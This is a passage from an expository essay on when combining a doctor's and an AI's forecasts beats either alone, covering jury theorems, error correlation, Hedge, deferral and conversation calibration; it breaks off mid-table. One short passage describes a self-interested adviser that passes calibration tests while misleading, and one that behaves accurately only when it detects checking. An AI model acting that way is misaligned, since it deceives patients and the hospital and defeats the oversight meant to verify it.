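For a yes-or-no decision, though, the hospital only has to know whether the frequency is above or below 50%. If 20% of the patients with a certain pair are ill, 17 cases are enough to put the pair on the correct side with 95% confidence. If 45% are ill, the same bound requires 600 cases, but a mistake lowers accuracy for those patients by only ten percentage points, compared with 60 in the 20% case. The hospital therefore needs the fewest cases for the pairs where a mistake would lower accuracy most.

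Choosing the best of many agents requires more evidence than checking one, because some will look good by luck. *The copier line* compared entries on ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI and human forecasts, with the market prices those entries had been shown. After correcting for the number of entries, it found none that demonstrably beat the prices and 442 that demonstrably did worse. Two entries that other people had singled out beforehand came closest, and the evidence for them is fairly strong if those two are considered alone.

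### When the record stops applying

All these numbers describe the agent and the patients that produced the record. If a company updates its model, the new version is a different agent, and its accuracy may be higher or lower. A hospital with ten cases a day whose AI changes every three months will finish measuring each version's accuracy about two weeks before the next one arrives, and will never fill in the table of pairs. Doctors change too, for example if they start to rely on the AI.

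A change in the patients can have the same effect even if neither agent changes. Across the two wards, the doctor judges 87% of patients correctly, but the rate is 92% in the east ward and 82% in the west. If the east ward closes, the doctor's accuracy falls by five points, and no one could predict this drop from the overall figure alone.

Some outcomes never become known. For example, a patient who goes home without treatment and recovers may or may not have had pneumonia. Suppose the hospital learns the diagnosis for 80% of patients and the AI is correct for 90% of those. Its accuracy over all patients could then be anything from 72% to 92%, and collecting more cases with the same share of diagnoses missing won't narrow the range. The missing cases may also be the ones that matter. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* notes that most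 public forecasts that can be scored are about athletes already near the top, whereas expert judgment matters most for those on the edge of selection.

Recorded outcomes can be wrong as well. If one recorded diagnosis in ten is wrong at random, an AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly will appear correct for 82%, and one that diagnoses 80% correctly will appear correct for 74%. The better AI still scores higher, but by eight percentage points instead of ten. *WOMAC* (2025), a paper on forecasting competitions, proves more generally that less noisy outcomes make the best forecaster more likely to win.

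The most serious problem is an adviser that wants a particular decision. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert who knows the true probabilities, has interests of its own, and must pass a calibration test. Truthful forecasts would pass, but other forecasts that serve the expert better may pass too. Foster and Vohra's survey gives the example of fund managers, who can look good for long periods by taking risks that rarely materialize but are very costly when they do. An adviser that misleads the hospital about one patient in a thousand, at random, has a 48% chance of handling 738 cases without misleading it once.

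An adviser that can tell when the hospital is checking poses an even worse problem, because it can be accurate only in those cases. Hoeffding's inequality then applies only to the cases the hospital checks, and a longer record provides no evidence about the adviser's accuracy in the others.

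## Proofs of what can be gained when something is known about shared errors

The hospital could need decades of outcomes to learn how often patients are ill for each pair of forecasts from the doctor and the AI. But it may know something less detailed about the errors the two share, such as that they rely mostly on different evidence. Condorcet's theorem assumes a lot of this kind of knowledge, and several newer proofs assume less.

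### Condorcet's theorem and common causes

Condorcet's theorem requires voters who err independently and are each right more than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern form in which all voters are equally accurate, and the probability that the majority is correct rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

For three voters who are each right 70% of the time, the earlier figure of 78.4% is the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are:

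0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Multiplying the probabilities like this requires the voters' errors to be independent. Suppose the three voters judge 20 patients and each misjudges six of them. The majority's score then depends on how often at least two voters misjudge the same patient.

| Where the mistakes fall | Patients that any two voters both misjudge | Majority right about |
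|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same patient | 0 | 20 |
| Independently (on average) | 1.8 | 15.7 |
| All three voters on three patients, the rest alone | 3 | 17 |
| Always exactly two voters together | 3 | 11 |
| Always all three voters together | 6 | 14 |

When the voters always err together, the majority is no better than a single voter, who is right for 70% of patients. When they always err in pairs, the majority is right for only 55%.

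A majority vote is always right when no two voters err on the same patient, so errors that are dependent in this way are better than independent ones. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues make this point about computer classifiers. A majority vote of dependent classifiers can be far more accurate than each classifier alone.

The third and fourth rows have the same error correlation between any two voters (about 0.29), yet the majority is right for 17 patients in one and 11 in the other. With three or more agents, a hospital that knows every pairwise error correlation still can't work out how often a majority vote will be right.

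In practice, errors tend to coincide. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it does not remove common causes such as shared evidence, shared methods, or a hot and noisy room. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's assumption requires the truth to be the latest common cause of all the votes, and that this condition often fails, arguably in every courtroom case.

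Assuming independence only among similar cases, such as equally clear X-rays, doesn't rescue the theorem, because it requires each voter to be right more than half the time and most readers will be wrong about misleading X-rays. Suppose five X-rays in six are clear and one is misleading. Each reader is right about 80% of the clear ones and 20% of the misleading ones, and for any given X-ray the readers err independently. Each reader is then right 70% of the time overall, as before, but a majority of three is right 76.4% of the time instead of 78.4%. Adding more readers raises the majority's accuracy only to about 83%, because a majority of thousands would be right about nearly every clear X-ray and wrong about nearly every misleading one.

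Copying can remove even this benefit. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes a model in which each voter adopts an opinion leader's answer with some fixed probability and otherwise judges independently. If the voters and the leader are each right with probability p, the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right only if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is about 29% for p = 0.7. Above this level, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is, so thousands of voters together are right 70% of the time, as often as the leader alone. An AI that all of a hospital's doctors consult could easily have this effect.

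### When the AI's link to the truth is uncertain

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, by Byun and Wilder, models a person who wants to estimate a quantity, such as how much a new drug will help, and can also see an AI's estimate. Both estimates are noisy signals of the truth, and the model does not assume that their errors are independent. In the main version, everything follows a normal distribution. The person's signal is the best estimate they can make alone.

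The person knows how much each signal varies and how closely the AI's signal follows their own. Both are cheap to learn, because one can ask an AI for thousands of estimates. What they don't know is how closely the AI's signal follows the truth, since learning that means running the trials and waiting for results. They are only willing to assume that the covariance between the AI's signal and the truth is at least some number δ. (Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. It is positive if they tend to be above average at the same time.)

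Much of the AI's signal may repeat what the person already thinks. The part that the person could not have predicted from their own signal is the *residual*:

residual = AI signal − (Cov(human signal, AI signal) / Var(human signal)) × human signal

If the person knew the full joint distribution, they could improve their estimate using any residual correlated with the truth, by adding a multiple of it if the correlation were positive or subtracting one if it were negative. Without that knowledge, they risk moving their estimate in the wrong direction.

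Byun and Wilder prove that if the AI's signal has some minimum positive covariance with the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's, the residual is positively correlated with the truth. Adding a small enough multiple of the residual then lowers the expected squared error, whatever the exact covariance is. A similar guarantee holds without assuming normal distributions if the AI's expected signal rises with the truth at some minimum rate and its expected error never rises with the person's error.

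If the errors may be positively correlated, the person needs more. Let γ be the largest covariance between the two agents' errors that the person considers possible. Adding some positive multiple of the AI's signal is then guaranteed to help exactly when

γ < δ × Var(human signal given truth) / Var(human signal)

The ratio on the right is the share of the variation in the person's signal that is noise. The more error the AI and the person may share, the more accurate the AI or the noisier the person's signal must be for the condition to hold.

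The proof is short. If the person adds b times the AI's signal to their own, their squared error changes by

b² × Var(AI signal) − 2b × Cov(truth − human signal, AI signal)

The covariance in the second term is at least κ, where κ = δ × ratio − γ. If κ is positive, the second term outweighs the first for any small enough b, because b² shrinks faster than b. The best guarantee comes from b = κ / Var(AI signal), which lowers the squared error by at least κ² / Var(AI signal).

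For example, if the ratio is 0.4, δ = 0.5, γ = 0.1 and the AI's signal has a variance of 1, then κ = 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1. The person should therefore add a tenth of the AI's signal, which guarantees an improvement of 0.1² / 1 = 0.01. If the truth also has a variance of 1, the person's squared error is 0.40 without the AI and 0.39 or less with it. Adding a multiple of the residual, rather than of the whole signal, guarantees a slightly larger improvement of about 0.014.

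In this model, the condition is that the AI's signal has a higher covariance with the truth than with the person's signal. In the example, these covariances are 0.5 and 0.4. The person can measure the 0.4 by comparing their estimates with the AI's, but has to assume the 0.5. If the covariance with the truth is only 0.3, adding a tenth of the AI's signal raises the squared error from 0.40 to 0.43.

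The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption that the person cannot check without outcomes, and current models did not meet the condition by default on the forecasting benchmarks mentioned earlier. It also compares the combined estimate only with the person's own, so the AI alone might still do better. In Byun and Wilder's simulations with an error correlation of 0.8, the combined estimate beat the person's only when the person's signal was noisier than the AI's. They regard relying on the AI in such cases as closer to automation than to complementarity.

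### Overruling a person on a yes-or-no decision

For a yes-or-no decision, the person acts if the chance of success is high enough to justify the cost. Byun and Wilder give a rule that calculates cautious lower and upper limits for this chance, which hold for every covariance the person considers possible. Under the rule, a "no" changes to a "yes" only if even the lower limit justifies acting, and a "yes" changes to a "no" only if even the upper limit does not. Otherwise the person's decision stands.

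The AI's signal makes the person's estimate more certain as well as moving it up or down, so adjusting only the estimate is not enough. If the expected benefit is still below the required level after a favourable signal, the extra certainty can make success less likely. The rule therefore overrules a "no" only when the cautiously adjusted estimate has passed the required level.

Using the numbers from the example, suppose a doctor should treat a patient if the treatment's benefit is more likely than not to be above zero. The doctor estimates the benefit at −0.1, which means a 44% chance that it is above zero, so the doctor would not treat based on that estimate alone.

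- If the AI's residual is 1, the chance is at least 52%, and the rule treats the patient.
- If the residual is 0.5, the rule cannot be sure that the chance is above 50%, so it follows the doctor.
- If the doctor's estimate had been −0.5, a 21% chance, the residual would have to be more than four standard deviations above its average to change the decision.

The AI therefore decides only close calls, and only when its estimate is well above or below what the doctor's would suggest.

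This result is consistent with the theorem of Peng and colleagues, even though the rule is deterministic, sometimes overrules the doctor when nobody is certain, and never does worse than the doctor, so it can't do worse than the less accurate of the two. A strategy is reliable in their sense only if it succeeds in every setting with calibrated agents. This rule has to succeed only where the signals are normal and the person knows everything except one covariance.

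The two wards with 76 patients are outside that family. Among the patients to whom the doctor gives a 30% chance of pneumonia, none is ill when the AI's estimate is 80%, and all are ill when it is 100%. In the normal model, the chance of illness would rise smoothly with the AI's signal, so it could not be zero at a fairly high signal and then jump to 100% at a higher one.

### Counting the same evidence twice

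A person can also know exactly how good the AI is and still make worse decisions by using its advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who treat the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence even though the two overlap. The revisions of the 227 radiologists described earlier fitted this pattern.

One example shows how valuable independent advice can be. A disease affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%, too low to justify a risky treatment. If the errors are independent, two flags raise it to 83%. But if the AI has looked at the same scan and repeats the doctor's flag, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who assumes independence will believe it is 83%.

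Most real cases are somewhere between these two. In the general model, the true value is normally distributed, and the doctor and the AI each average the results of equally informative tests. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's tests that the doctor has also seen. The doctor knows how accurate the AI is, but combines the two estimates as if λ were zero.

Precision is one divided by the variance, so it grows in proportion to the number of tests. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows before any test, τ_H for the doctor's tests and τ_A for the AI's. The squared error of the doctor with AI advice is

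1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is what the squared error would be if the tests did not overlap. The second is the penalty for the errors that the doctor's and the AI's tests share. Comparing the sum with the squared error of the doctor alone, 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), shows that the advice helps exactly when

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

If the doctor has already seen less than half of the AI's evidence, the right-hand side is negative, and even a very weak AI helps. With more overlap, the AI has to be strong enough to make up for the double counting.

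Suppose the doctor has six test results, and what everyone knows beforehand is worth another six. The doctor has seen two-thirds of the AI's tests. The formula gives (6 + 6) × (4/3 − 1) = 4, so the advice helps only if the AI has more than four tests. In the table, the squared error before any test is 1.

| AI's tests | Of these, seen by the doctor | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI advice | Best use of the two estimates |
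|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.449 | 0.400 |

Each row illustrates one of the paper's three regimes. With three tests, the AI makes the doctor worse (*impairment*), even though the AI has one result the doctor lacks. With six, the doctor and the AI together do better than either alone (*complementarity*). With nine, the AI alone does best (*automation*), and the doctor's involvement only adds double counting. The switch from complementarity to automation comes at about 6.6 tests.

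How the regimes follow one another depends on the overlap. Amin and colleagues work through three values for a doctor whose tests are worth as much as the prior knowledge, as here:

- At an overlap of 0.45, there is no impairment. The doctor with the AI does best until the AI has about 1.5 times as much evidence as the doctor, and after that the AI alone does.
- At 0.67, all three regimes occur in turn as the AI improves, much as in the table.
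- At 0.85, the combination is never best. The hospital should use the doctor alone until the AI has more evidence than the doctor, and then the AI alone.

The middle regime disappears at an overlap of 0.75. This limit is higher if the doctor's tests are worth more relative to the prior knowledge.

A better AI does not necessarily have a smaller share of evidence that the doctor has already seen. If it gathers more tests at random from the same pool, that share stays about the same. The share falls only if the AI gains access to new kinds of evidence or the doctor starts looking at different things.

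The doctor could avoid the mistake of double counting. A doctor who knew the overlap and weighted the two estimates correctly would get the results in the last column, which are never worse than either agent alone. Byun and Wilder's condition holds in this model whenever the AI has seen a test that the doctor has not, so adding a small enough multiple of the AI's estimate would then help. The doctor in the first row loses accuracy by giving the AI's estimate too much weight.

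Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This conclusion is stronger than their model supports, because the AI in it can use only the evidence it has access to. Suppose the AI can only ever see the six tests in the second row, and the doctor's other two results come from examining the patient in person. Then the AI never reaches 6.6 tests, and the doctor with AI advice remains the best choice, even with the double counting.

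### A claimed cutoff for error correlation

In these proofs, more shared error makes a gain smaller or harder to guarantee. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim a much stronger result, an impossibility theorem under which every rule that uses two agents' answers and confidence is strictly less accurate than the better agent once the correlation between their errors is above a certain threshold.

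This can't be right, because always following the better agent is such a rule, and it is exactly as accurate as that agent. The theorem contradicts itself, because this rule is listed in the theorem as one that equals the better agent's accuracy.

The weaker claim that no rule does better than the better agent above the threshold is also false. The paper's example is a pair of radiologists who are each right 75% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.8, which it describes as probably too high for any gain. Out of 80 scans, they are both right on about 57 and both wrong on about 17, and each is the only one to be right on about three. If the one who is right is also the more confident on those six scans, following the more confident radiologist gives 63 correct answers, compared with 60 for each alone.

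A gain is also possible when signals are normally distributed, as the paper assumes. If the two radiologists are equally good and their noise is jointly normal but not identical, averaging their signals cancels some of the noise and keeps all the information about the truth. At an error correlation of 0.8, this would raise their accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little to matter to most hospitals. The gain shrinks gradually as the correlation rises and reaches zero only when the two signals are identical.

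## Proofs of what can be gained by learning from outcomes and by conversation

A hospital can learn from its own records how a doctor's errors and an AI's are related, rather than assume an answer. According to Peng and colleagues, most successful methods of combining forecasts rely either on independent errors or on data about how the agents' forecasts and the outcomes occur together. They recommend collecting the data, since nobody can guarantee that a doctor and an AI err independently. Another option is to let the agents revise their forecasts after hearing each other's. The theorem by Peng and colleagues covers neither approach, because it is about fixed rules that use one forecast per agent and no past outcomes.

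### Learning whom to follow

The simplest learning method gives every agent a weight and lowers it when the agent is wrong. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes the standard version, called Hedge:

1. Each agent starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each patient, the hospital picks an agent at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and follows its decision.
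3. Once the diagnosis is known, the hospital multiplies the weight of every agent that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a fixed learning rate.

Regret is the expected number of mistakes beyond those of the best single agent in hindsight. For K agents and T patients, the lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) prove that regret is at most √(2T ln K) with a suitable learning rate. *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) shows that the exact worst case is half that, √(T ln K / 2). With a doctor and an AI, the worst case is about 19 extra mistakes in 1,000 patients and 59 in 10,000, so the extra error rate falls from 1.9 to 0.6 percentage points.

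The bound holds for any set of patients, even one chosen by an opponent, provided the opponent can't predict the random picks. It therefore covers an AI that gives good advice for months and then starts giving bad advice. However, every patient counts the same, so an adviser that misleads the hospital about one very important patient adds only one mistake to the total.

Complementarity requires doing better than the best agent, and Hedge only matches the best agent. In the two wards with 76 patients, it would still make about ten mistakes per 76 patients, as each agent does. The hospital can do better by running a separate copy of Hedge for each pair of forecasts, with "treat" and "don't treat" as the options instead of the two agents. If η is 0.5, the first healthy patient with forecasts of 30% and 80% lowers the weight of "treat" from 1 to 0.61, and the chance of treating the next patient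 with those forecasts from 50% to 38%. If more such wards follow, the hospital makes about 1.6 mistakes on this pair in total, however many patients there are. The wards have six pairs, so it makes about ten mistakes across all of them, while each agent goes on making ten in every 76 patients.

If each agent uses ten different forecasts, there are 100 pairs, and the total regret against the best decision for each pair is at most √(100 × T ln 2 / 2). The bound per patient falls to five percentage points after about 13,900 patients, or just under four years at ten a day. Estimating the frequency of illness for each pair to within five points would take 73,800 patients. Hedge needs far fewer because it only has to make good decisions.

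### Sending each case to one agent

Hedge needs a forecast from both agents for every patient. In *learning to defer*, a system first assigns each case to either the AI or the doctor, so the doctor sees only some of the patients. The most accurate rule sends a case to the doctor whenever the doctor has a higher chance than the AI of being right, given the information available to the system. The hospital estimates these chances from past cases.

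Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, proved that the system achieves this only if its estimates are fine-grained enough to separate the cases where the doctor is better from the rest. When the doctor uses information that the system lacks, the system may be unable to separate them, however much data it has. Suppose the AI is right for 80% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray. The doctor also talks to them, and is right for 95% of those who describe their symptoms clearly and 55% of the others. If the two groups are equally large, the doctor averages 75%, so a system that sees only the X-ray gives every case to the AI and gets 80% right. Sending the patients who describe their symptoms clearly to the doctor and the others to the AI would get 87.5% right.

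The opposite problem arises when the system can see everything the doctor uses. The more detailed the doctor's knowledge is, the more of it the system must learn before it can decide when to defer, and it may learn so much that it no longer needs the doctor.

### Each agent needs cases where it is better

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out when mixing two agents can beat both. They divide cases into groups and assume that the combined loss in each group lies between the two agents' losses there. Loss can be any measure of error. Let a be the algorithm's loss in a group, h the doctor's, and w the weight on the doctor. Then

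combined loss = average of a − average of w × (a − h)

If the algorithm is at least as good as the doctor on average, there is complementarity exactly when the last term is positive. For that, the doctor must be better in some group and get enough weight there to make up for the groups where the doctor is worse. If one agent is at least as good as the other in every group, complementarity is impossible.

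In their examples, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. The patients are split into two groups of equal size, and the doctor's weight is 25% in group 1 and 75% in group 2.

| Example | Doctor's loss in groups 1 and 2 | Algorithm's loss | Combined loss | Average combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
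| Small differences | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.51 and 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Large differences | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.44 and 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Both worse in group 1 | 1.48 and 0.02 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.77 and 0.13 | 0.45 |

Only the last two combinations beat the algorithm. The third shows that the agents can find the same cases hard, as long as the size of their advantage varies enough. Putting more weight on the wrong agent can make the combination worse than either agent alone. In the first example, a weight of 90% on the doctor in group 1 and 10% in group 2 raises the combined loss to 0.79.

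Even with complementarity, at least one group in this model cannot do better than it would with the doctor alone. In the second example, the average loss for group 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. Patients in that group would be right to object to the algorithm, even though it helps patients overall.

Donahue and colleagues also proved that giving the doctor the same weight in every group never achieves complementarity. The result concerns weighting losses and doesn't apply to averaging forecasts, which lowered the squared error in the two wards.

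### Cases that no model can tell apart

A hospital usually doesn't know in advance which groups of patients its doctors judge better than a model does. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) gives a way to find them. The hospital chooses a class of models, such as all neural networks of a certain design, and divides the patients into groups within which no model in the class is of much further use, meaning that the covariance between any model's forecasts and the outcomes is at most a small number α. It then checks whether the doctor's forecasts still help within each group by fitting a straight line that predicts the outcome from them.

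They proved that in every group, and for every model in the class,

squared error using the doctor's forecast ≤ model's squared error − 4 × Cov(outcome, doctor's forecast)² + 2α

Fitting a line lowers the squared error below that of the best constant forecast by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the doctor's forecasts. Numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least four times the squared covariance. No model in the class can improve on the constant forecast by more than 2α.

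For example, suppose that 100 patients look the same to every model and half of them are ill. The models can do no better than predict a 50% chance of illness for each patient, which gives a squared error of 0.25. The doctor says "ill" for 40 of the 50 ill patients and 10 of the 50 healthy ones. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the guaranteed reduction is 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. The fitted line predicts an 80% chance of illness when the doctor says "ill" and 20% otherwise, and its squared error is 0.16, which is lower by 0.09.

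If the doctor's forecasts do not covary with the outcomes in a group, the line is flat and the hospital ignores the forecasts for that group. The method can therefore help even when the models are more accurate than the doctor on average. Alur and colleagues applied it to chest X-rays of patients who might have a collapsed lung. The algorithms did better than the physicians overall, but the physicians' judgment could improve the predictions for a group that made up nearly 30% of patients.

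### Keeping a combined forecast calibrated to both agents

Doctors often give a yes or no instead of a probability. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, combine such answers with a model's forecast using Bayes' rule. When the doctor says yes,

combined odds = AI's odds × (share of ill patients the doctor calls ill) / (share of healthy patients the doctor calls ill)

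If the AI forecasts a 40% chance that a patient is ill, and the doctor calls 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients ill, then the doctor's judgment that this patient is ill raises the forecast to 73%. This method of combining the two judgments has few numbers to estimate, and as few as ten cases with known answers were enough in tests. On one set of everyday images, people mislabelled 4.6%, the model 6.1%, and the two combined 2.9%.

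The formula assumes that the two agents' errors are independent given the truth. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that when the person and the model use the same information, this assumption becomes a bigger problem as the model improves. Suppose the model already gives the true probability for a patient, 80%, and the doctor has no further information. A yes from the doctor adds nothing, but the formula raises the forecast to 94%. In their experiment with images that people had labelled, the best-calibrated version of the model never gave the best combination. The best-calibrated version did give the best combination in a test on skin lesions, where a simulated person had only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion, and the model had only the photograph.

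The same paper examines whether any combined forecast can stay calibrated to what both agents know, assuming that the system receives the model's probabilities but only one yes-or-no answer from the person. The best possible combination is then calibrated within the groups of cases that the model's forecasts distinguish but not, in general, within the groups that the person distinguishes. For example, a doctor may say yes for patients in a group where 60% are ill and in another where 90% are, and the system cannot tell which group a yes comes from.

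The hospital can avoid this problem by asking for many independent answers about the same case, which gradually reveal the doctor's probability, or by calibrating the model within the doctor's groups from the start. The problem also doesn't arise if the doctor states a probability. The true frequency of the outcome for each pair of forecasts is calibrated given both, and the only difficulty is collecting enough cases to learn it.

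### Agreement between rational agents

Two agents can also combine what they know through conversation. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational agents cannot "agree to disagree" if they start from a common prior, which here means the same probability for every possible state of the world. They may then learn different things, but if their forecasts are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, the forecasts must be equal.

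Announcing a forecast once isn't enough to make it common knowledge in this sense, because the listener may revise their own forecast and the speaker may then revise in turn. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) proved that agents who keep announcing their current forecasts come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages. This bound doesn't depend on how much each agent knows, and it still holds if each message is only a two-bit summary of the forecast.

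People do not respond to each other's forecasts the way rational agents would. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. After telling Bob her forecast, a rational Alice should expect his next one to be 90% on average. It may be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she has no reason to expect him to move only part of the way toward her forecast.

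The theorem's assumptions are demanding, especially the common prior, which a doctor and an AI trained on millions of records are unlikely to share. Aaronson also gives a procedure for agents with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he calls it impractical. Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy, since two agents who always say 50% agree immediately. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Aaronson's result leaves open the question of when the agreed forecast is approximately correct.

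### Conversation calibration

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replaced the common prior with a condition that one can check against outcomes. A conversation about one patient goes as follows:

1. The AI looks at its data and gives a forecast.
2. The doctor, who has other information, hears it and replies with a forecast.
3. If the two forecasts are within ε of each other, the conversation ends and the latest forecast stands.
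4. Otherwise the AI gives a revised forecast, the doctor replies, and so on until they are within ε.
5. Both learn the diagnosis before the next patient arrives.

The AI is *conversation-calibrated* if, for every round k in which it speaks and every pair of forecasts v and v′,

Σₜ 1[AI says v in round k] × 1[doctor said v′ in round k − 1] × (v − yₜ) = 0

The sum is over all patients t whose conversation reached round k. Here yₜ is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise, and each 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In words, a fraction v of the patients for whom the doctor has just said v′ and the AI replies v must be ill. The condition for the doctor is the same with the roles exchanged.

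This rules out the error in the two wards, where the doctor gave 30% to seven patients to whom the AI had given 80%, and none of them was ill. A conversation-calibrated doctor who has heard 80% can say 30% only if three in ten of the patients who receive both forecasts are ill. The doctor would have to say 0% for these seven, or group them with other patients to whom the AI gave 80% and give a forecast that fits the whole group, such as 80% for all 35.

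More generally, a conversation-calibrated reply is never less accurate than the forecast it follows. Among patients who got the same forecast v′ followed by the same reply v, the share who are ill is v. Rounding v therefore gives the best single decision for the group, so it is right at least as often as rounding v′. Replacing v′ with v also lowers the group's average squared error by exactly (v − v′)².

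The second fact limits the length of the conversations. Suppose at least a share δ of patients are still under discussion after a round. The last two forecasts for each of them differ by more than ε, so the average squared error over all patients has fallen by at least ε²δ in that round. Squared error starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so

number of rounds ≤ 1 / (ε²δ)

With ε and δ both 0.1, the agents come within ten percentage points of each other for at least 90% of patients after at most 1,000 rounds. If the AI's first forecasts are calibrated, their squared error is at most 1/4, which lowers the limit to 250 rounds. No doctor would have time for 250 rounds, but actual conversations may be much shorter. In the two wards, a doctor who makes full use of the AI's first forecast can diagnose all 76 patients in a single reply.

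If the agents exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities, a similar condition gives a limit of 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 for the same values, where ε measures how much worse each agent expects the other's recommendation to be than its own.

Collina and colleagues also show how to make any existing model conversation-calibrated. The first forecast stays unchanged. For later rounds, the AI sorts the doctor's last forecast into narrow ranges and runs a separate calibration algorithm for each range and round. This works whatever the doctor does, but the proof requires on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is a billion cases before any constant factor, or more than 270,000 years at ten patients a day. That number is enough for any sequence of patients, so a hospital with a stable source of patients might need far fewer cases.

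The full guarantee also requires the doctor to be conversation-calibrated, which an algorithm can't ensure. But if only the AI is conversation-calibrated, each of its replies is still at least as accurate as the forecast the doctor has just given. A hospital can therefore ask the doctor first and then use the AI's reply, without assuming anything about the doctor's calibration.

The guarantee for the doctor is weaker when the AI speaks first, because its baseline is the doctor's first reply, which the AI may have influenced. A doctor who simply repeats a calibrated AI's forecast is conversation-calibrated, and the conversation ends at once with a forecast as accurate as the AI's. If the doctor would have been more accurate alone, the hospital loses accuracy. The result still can't be less accurate than the AI alone, so it meets the standard of reliability that fixed rules cannot meet.

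### When conversation brings all the information together

Two agents can agree and still leave much of what they know unused. In the two-coin example, both say 50% and the conversation ends, although they could have been certain if they had pooled their information.

Conversation can still achieve things that no formula can. Suppose illness raises a blood value by 1 and good health lowers it by 1, while a drug the patient takes also raises or lowers it by 1, whether or not the patient is ill. The AI sees only the total change, and the doctor knows only the drug's effect.

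| Total | AI's forecast | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 100% | 1/4 |
| 0 | 50% | 1/2 |
| −2 | 0% | 1/4 |

The doctor always forecasts 50%, because knowing the drug alone gives no information about the illness. A rule that uses only these first forecasts can be right about at most 75% of patients. But when the AI forecasts 50%, the doctor knows that the drug and the illness have cancelled out. The patient must then be healthy if the drug raises the value and ill if the drug lowers it, so a single reply makes every diagnosis correct.

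Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, used a similar example to prove that interaction is necessary, and then asked when it is enough. Their benchmark is the best rule in a class of joint rules, which use both agents' information. Each agent also has its own class of rules, which use only what that agent sees. The *weak-learning condition* is that, for any population of cases, if some joint rule beats the best constant forecast, then at least one agent has a rule in its own class that also beats that forecast, if only slightly.

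The agents must also meet a stricter version of conversation calibration. Within each group of cases where the partner has just said v′ and the agent replies v, none of the agent's own rules may have a lower squared error than the reply. If both agents meet this condition for long enough, they reach a round where neither could improve the forecasts much with its own rules, even within the cases that share a forecast.

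Suppose a joint rule were still clearly more accurate than the final forecasts. It would have to beat the constant forecast v in some group of cases that all have the forecast v. By the weak-learning condition, one agent alone could then beat v in that group too, but neither agent can. The final forecasts are therefore nearly as accurate as the best joint rule.

Weighted sums meet the condition, so if each agent's rules are weighted sums of what it sees, with limits on the weights, the conversation ends up about as accurate as the best weighted sum of everything both agents see. In the blood-test example, the total minus the drug's effect is such a sum and gives the diagnosis exactly. For the two coins, the best weighted sum is a constant 50%, so the theorem guarantees no more accuracy than that constant gives. The bound on the remaining error also shrinks slowly. For rational agents with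 a common prior, it shrinks with the sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds.

This condition is weaker than the diminishing returns that earlier results on pooling required. In the blood-test example, conversation works even though the returns increase. The doctor's knowledge of the drug does not lower the squared error on its own, but lowers it by 0.125 once the AI has given its forecast.

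Other lower bounds in *Collaborative Prediction* show that the proof needs both of its conditions. If the weak-learning condition fails, there is a population where a joint rule helps but neither agent alone can beat a constant forecast. Always giving that constant passes both agents' checks but is worse than the joint rule. The agents also have to check each forecast value separately, because forecasts that match each agent's best rule only over all cases taken together can be clearly worse than the best joint rule, even with weighted sums.

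### What each method requires

| Method | Past cases with known outcomes | What has to be true of the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Needed, from any source | Both give a forecast for every case |
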